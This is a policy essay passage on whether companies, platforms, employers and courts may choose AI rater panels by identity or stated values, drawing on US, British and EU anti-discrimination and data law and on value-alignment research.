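A company can put together a panel of older women by recruiting them, by giving more weight to ratings it already has from them, or by telling a model to imitate them. The user may not notice the difference, but different laws apply.

Recruiting creates the most legal risk. If a company gave rating jobs only to Black workers because a client wanted a Black panel, its position would look much like the telephone marketer's. It would have one better argument, because a panel may need Black raters to find out what Black people think, whereas the marketer used race to make its callers more persuasive. Survey researchers set quotas for the same reason. But US job law has no general exception that lets private employers treat race as a qualification, and Alaimo declined to create one, so a company that pays raters for regular work shouldn't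 count on this argument.

Title VII allows a narrow exception when a job requires someone of a particular sex or religion. Privacy would rarely justify this exception for raters, who never meet the user. Title VII doesn't protect independent contractors, and Section 1981 covers race but not sex or religion, so a freelance rater who loses work because of her sex may have to rely on state law.

British and European law is more flexible about race but stricter about some kinds of work. Britain's Equality Act 2010 and the EU's equality directives let an employer require a particular race, sex or religion if this is a genuine requirement of the job and proportionate to a legitimate aim. But a customer's prejudice does not meet this test. In 2017 the EU's top court held that a client's objection to an engineer's headscarf did not make working without one a genuine requirement of her job. A company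 in Britain might not escape these rules by calling its raters independent. The arbitrators in *Jivraj* controlled their own work, but many raters follow detailed instructions under close supervision, so they look more like employees.

Reusing stored ratings doesn't directly take anyone's job, but it involves personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart give special protection to data on race, religion and political opinions, though not on sex or age. A company usually needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use such data. A rater who disclosed her religion for a research project has not necessarily agreed to let a company sell "Catholic panels". Removing names may not make the data anonymous, because a few traits and a long record of ratings can identify someone in a small group.

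British law also lets an organization use data on race or religion to check whether it treats groups equally, under a provision that doesn't cover decisions about particular people. A developer might therefore rely on this provision to check whether a panel leaves out Muslims, but not to choose which Muslims sit on the panel.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Several states, including Virginia and Colorado, require consent to use data on race or religion, but their laws mostly exclude people acting as workers. California's law covers workers too. Users also need protection, because an assistant that matches them by religion has to know their religion.

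A company that simulates a group hires nobody and may need no individual's records, so it avoids most of these rules. But simulation is also the method most likely to replace a group's real opinions with a stereotype. A company that wants to avoid legal trouble therefore has a reason to choose the least accurate method. Regulators could reduce this incentive by clarifying when companies may recruit raters by identity and by requiring them to tell users when a panel is simulated.

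The EU's AI Act has no rule about who may choose the people who set an AI's values. For high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, public benefits, policing and courts, it requires sound labeling practices, checks for bias, and data that adequately represents the people the system will affect. It lets developers of these systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias if nothing else will work, which is different from letting a customer choose a panel by religion. The Act also bans systems that infer someone's race, politics or religion from biometric data such as a face. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026.

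A July 2025 US executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that developers had not deliberately made partisan. It exempted judgments that the user asks for or can easily see. A conservative panel that a user openly selects would fit that exemption better than one hidden in a model's training.

### Four possible rules

A government or a company could adopt one of four rules about choosing panels by identity. Most supporters of these rules had parliaments, juries or taxis in mind rather than AI.

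| Rule | Who supports it, or something close to it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Gordon and colleagues, for moderators; OpenAI, which anticipates several defaults with different values | No single set of values suits everyone |
| Adding groups but not excluding them | Phillips and Mansbridge, for parliaments; Fukurai, for juries | People with little power may have relevant experience that others lack |
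| A fixed, representative panel | The designers of Anthropic's 2023 public constitution; the US Supreme Court, for jury pools only | Nobody can choose a panel to get a particular answer |
| A ban on choosing by identity | The US Supreme Court, for strikes based on race or sex; the drivers suing Uber, for sex | Individuals should not lose a place because of their group |

A rule that suits a private conversation can be dangerous in a welfare office. The right rule depends mainly on whom the answer affects and whether those people agreed to the panel or can easily leave.

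### Private advice

The case for free choice is strongest when the widow asks whether to move in with her son, because she is already free to choose which people she asks for advice. OpenAI's idea of offering several defaults would give her a similar choice without making her write instructions.

The drivers' argument against Uber is weaker against an AI company, because only women can use Uber's setting, while an AI company could offer every panel to everyone. The widow's nephew could also ask for the views of women over 65. The company, rather than the widow, must still obey employment law, because the men who rate answers have a legitimate interest in their jobs.

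A rule that let her add groups but never exclude any would prevent some narrow-minded advice, but it would also stop her from simply asking what women her age think. The assistant could instead offer a second answer from a mixed panel, especially when the two answers differ. A fixed representative panel is a sensible default for people who don't want to choose.

The argument for a ban is that the company would be selling stereotypes. That is a good reason to ban misleading labels, but a weak reason to stop an adult from asking for a perspective she could seek from her friends. The label "Women over 65 recommend this" is false if the company consulted nobody, and misleading if only 55% of them agreed.

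A user's choice should affect the AI's values but not what it says about facts. Sorensen and colleagues describe a model that predicts moral judgments about refusing a vaccine. It gives a 94% chance that a rater who puts the common good first will call refusing immoral, and a 92% chance that one who puts individual liberty first will call it moral. Both raters should get the same answer about how well the vaccine works.

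A user's private choice may also affect someone else. For example, a parent might pick a religious panel to set the values of a child's homework assistant. Banning this would go too far, since parents can already choose religious schools. But a teenager who asks about abuse at home should get the same safety advice whichever panel the parent chose.

### A community's rules for comments

The moderators of a forum for Catholic parents could reasonably want Catholics to decide which jokes about the Pope are acceptable. The forum's members joined a Catholic community and can leave. Gordon and colleagues defend a moderator's choice by arguing that no filter can satisfy everyone when people disagree this much.

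In the United States, a legal ban would also raise free speech problems. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that platforms engage in protected expression when they decide which posts to show. The marketing company in Ferrill's case made a related argument, that race-matched calls were political speech, but raised it too late for the court to consider. A forum may therefore have a right to choose whose taste it follows without having a right to hire moderators by race.

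Free choice of raters is harder to defend on a platform that people need for work or to reach their whole town, because someone who loses an account there can't simply move to a similar forum. Phillips's and Mansbridge's arguments apply best here. If few of a platform's raters are Muslim, the platform has a good reason to add more before setting a rule on religious insults, but no comparable reason to exclude everyone else, because the rule will bind them too.

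A fixed representative panel would stop moderators from picking allies, but it could fail small groups. If 2% of users are Muslim, a proportionate panel of twelve will usually have no Muslim member. The platform would do better to recruit extra Muslim raters, ask them to explain their judgments, and give those explanations to the whole panel. The panel could then draw on their knowledge even if they were outnumbered.

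A reasonable rule would let small voluntary communities choose freely if they publish the choice, and let large platforms add groups to a broad panel but not remove any. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove posts, and all but the smallest must handle complaints. A platform could include the panel's make-up in those reasons.

### Screening applicants and judging employees

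An employer's right to decide who interviews applicants doesn't necessarily entitle it to decide whose judgments its screening software follows. An employer is responsible for what its interviewers do, and software can apply one panel's preferences to thousands of people who never agreed to them.

Suppose an AI scores applicants for "leadership", using the judgments of male managers, and passes 60% of men but 45% of women. Women's pass rate is 75% of men's. US guidelines generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence that a test puts a group at a disadvantage. The employer would then have to show that the test is relevant to the job, whether the raters were all men or a mixed panel.

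A legal argument supports including women when the manager judges harassment. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that courts should judge a woman's complaint of sexual harassment from the viewpoint of a reasonable woman, because a supposedly neutral standard could ignore women's experience. Other courts have preferred the viewpoint of a reasonable person in the employee's position. Under either standard, the manager could not choose only men who share his sense of humor.

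A representative panel prevents the most obvious abuse but can still reward irrelevant qualities. For example, its members may prefer a confident applicant to a competent one. The employer should first write down what the job requires, then check whether the panel's scores predict good work. For public benefits, the law usually defines who qualifies, and officials should not replace that definition with any panel's idea of who deserves help.

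Employers and benefit offices should therefore not be allowed to choose deciders by race, sex, age, religion or politics in individual cases. They should recruit widely, check which groups are missing and settle who is on the panel before they see any applicants. This is close to a ban, but it still allows adding people to the pool, which is what Jay-Z asked for.

### Courts and police

A police department could use AI to decide which online threats to investigate, and a court could use it to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In both cases, the government can enforce decisions based on the AI's answer, and the people affected can't opt out.

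Almost no one here defends letting users choose freely. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning in *Nelson*, even an agreement between prosecution and defense would not justify selecting people by identity. Fukurai's argument for guaranteed minority seats on juries could support adding minority raters to a police panel, but a government that reserves seats by race must now expect a constitutional challenge.

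Recruiting a broad pool and drawing panels from it at random would avoid that problem and prevent either side from picking allies. Some uses would still be unacceptable, because even a representative panel's opinion that a defendant looks dangerous is not evidence. The AI Act treats many AI systems used by police and courts as high-risk, and it bans using only a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime.

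US courts have been more willing to allow the use of sex as a factor when it makes a prediction more accurate. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score that took the defendant's sex into account, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. Because the case concerned the sex of the person being assessed, it does not support choosing men or women to decide what counts as dangerous. That is closer to what the US Supreme Court forbade for juries.

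Police, prosecutors, defendants and judges should not be able to pick a panel by identity for a particular case. If an AI's answer depends heavily on whose values it follows, that is a good reason to leave the question to a judge or a real jury.

### Choosing by stated values

The widow could ask for advice that gives weight to independence and family duty instead of asking for women over 65. Sorensen and colleagues argue that this is fairer and more predictive. People don't choose their race or where they were born, but they can reflect on their values and change them. The danger is in profiles that a company infers without asking, which may be wrong or reveal something the person wanted to keep private.

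Mitic and colleagues suggest that a short menu of values could serve many people. They gave 27 models the ten dilemmas from their survey of Americans and kept the 23 whose answers were consistent enough. None of these put autonomy or helpfulness first, although 37% of the Americans surveyed did. The newest models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which later models have replaced.

To compare menus, they multiplied the weight a person gives each value by the weight a model gives it, and added up the results:

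score = Σ (person's weight × model's weight).

Suppose someone gives autonomy a weight of 40% and safety, helpfulness, honesty and equity 15% each. A model with all its weight on autonomy scores 0.40, the highest possible. A model with 16% on autonomy and the rest split equally among the other four values scores 0.19. The difference, 0.21, is the person's "regret" with the second model.

Average regret was 0.140 with all 23 existing models to choose from. A menu of two options, one devoted to honesty and one to autonomy, cut it to 0.074. Adding a safety option cut it to 0.032, but people who put equity first were then worse off than with the existing models. Adding a fourth option, for equity, cut average regret to 0.014.

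These figures exaggerate the appeal of models built around a single value. In the example, a model with the same mix of values as the person scores 0.25, while a model built only around autonomy scores 0.40. Most people would probably prefer the first model. Mitic and colleagues acknowledge that if they instead measure how closely a model matches a person's mix, the best small menu has three options that are more balanced, which still supports offering a short menu but not extreme choices.

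Choosing raters by their values also makes flattery easier, though an assistant could offset this by giving the best argument against its own advice. The manager should not be able to choose either male raters or raters who value "toughness", because his employees have to live with the panel he chooses.

### Asking the public

A developer can also ask a broad group of people to help write one set of rules for everybody. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organizers looked for statements that people in different opinion groups supported, and Anthropic trained a model on the result.

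This prevents any user from picking a panel to get a particular answer. But looking for broad agreement leaves out many of the disputes that make people want their own panel. In the 2023 project, participants split over whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty. Leaving out both sides' statements doesn't settle the question, and the model still has to answer when a user asks about compulsory vaccination.

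OpenAI's 2025 project dealt with disputes more directly because it asked people about specific answers, but the company still had the final say. Public input would have more authority if a developer promised in advance either to adopt any proposal that met a stated level of support or to publish its reasons for refusing.

Neither project is a substitute for letting private users choose. A public process is better suited to setting the limits that apply to everyone and the default for people who choose nothing. Within those limits, the widow can still ask for a different point of view.

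### Publishing the panel and hearing objections

For decisions that affect other people, a workable version of the right to object that Gordon and colleagues propose could borrow the three steps of a Batson challenge:

1. The deployer publishes the make-up of the pool and the panel, the method of selection and the date of the choice. A person whom the decision affects can then point to a group that is missing or unusually large.
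2. The deployer explains the choice, using reasons it recorded at the time.
3. An independent reviewer reruns the decision with panels drawn at random from the pool. If the answer often changes and the reasons are weak, a new panel decides.

No court can carry out the third step, but a reviewer can rerun a jury-learning system in minutes. The reviewer also would not have to decide whether the deployer meant to discriminate, as a judge must under *Batson*.

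The date matters because a deployer could try several panels and keep the one it likes. Suppose a randomly drawn panel has a 20% chance of clearing a message that most panels would call harassment. If the manager tries k independent panels, the chance that at least one clears it is

1 − 0.8^k,

which is 67% for five panels and 89% for ten. He could then publish the make-up of a perfectly balanced panel. The system should therefore record every panel he tries, or make him choose one before he sees the message.

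Publication could expose raters in small groups, so deployers should publish totals and let the reviewer see the details in confidence. It could also lead people to reject a sound decision because they dislike the panel's make-up. That is a real drawback, but if the panel were hidden, nobody could object if the manager had filled it with his friends.

### When a value stands in for race or religion

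One objection to choosing people by their stated values is that a company could use those values to select the same groups indirectly. How well this works depends on the value. Suppose 200 of 1,000 raters are Catholic. If 90% of the Catholics and 5% of the others say they follow Church teaching on marriage, a panel of people who say so will be 82% Catholic. If 55% of the Catholics and 45% of the others say privacy is very important to them, a panel chosen on that basis will be 23% Catholic, close to the 20% in the pool.

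When Sorensen and colleagues grouped people by value profiles on a survey of political opinions, one group was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal, although the profiles did not include anyone's politics. But on ratings of chatbot safety, each group mixed people of different races, sexes and ages. The survey by Mitic and colleagues showed that opinions on specific political issues indicate someone's politics well, but broad values such as honesty do not.

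For private advice, the overlap does little harm. A user who asks for Catholic teaching on marriage will get mostly Catholic views, as they wanted. For a decision about other people, the deployer should have to show that the value is relevant to the question. A police department might ask for raters who "trust the police" to judge whether a post is threatening. That would probably remove many Black raters, and Washington State presumes strikes against jurors who distrust the police invalid for the same reason. Trust in the police also has little to do with whether a post is a threat.

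Under British and EU employment law, a neutral requirement that puts a racial or religious group at a disadvantage is illegal unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In the United States, Title VII has a similar rule for employers. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the order did not repeal the law or stop workers from suing.

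A reviewer could also test whether a value is standing in for race or religion. The reviewer would draw a second panel from the raters who hold the value, matching the racial and religious mix of the whole pool, and compare its answers with the first panel's. If the answers differ, the value alone doesn't explain the first panel's decision. The second panel would only be a check, so nobody would gain or lose a place because of race or religion.

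Even a panel that passes this test can be unfair. The manager might ask for raters who "don't take offense easily". His employees would have good reason to object whether most of those raters were men or half were women, because he would have chosen the panel for the answer he wanted.
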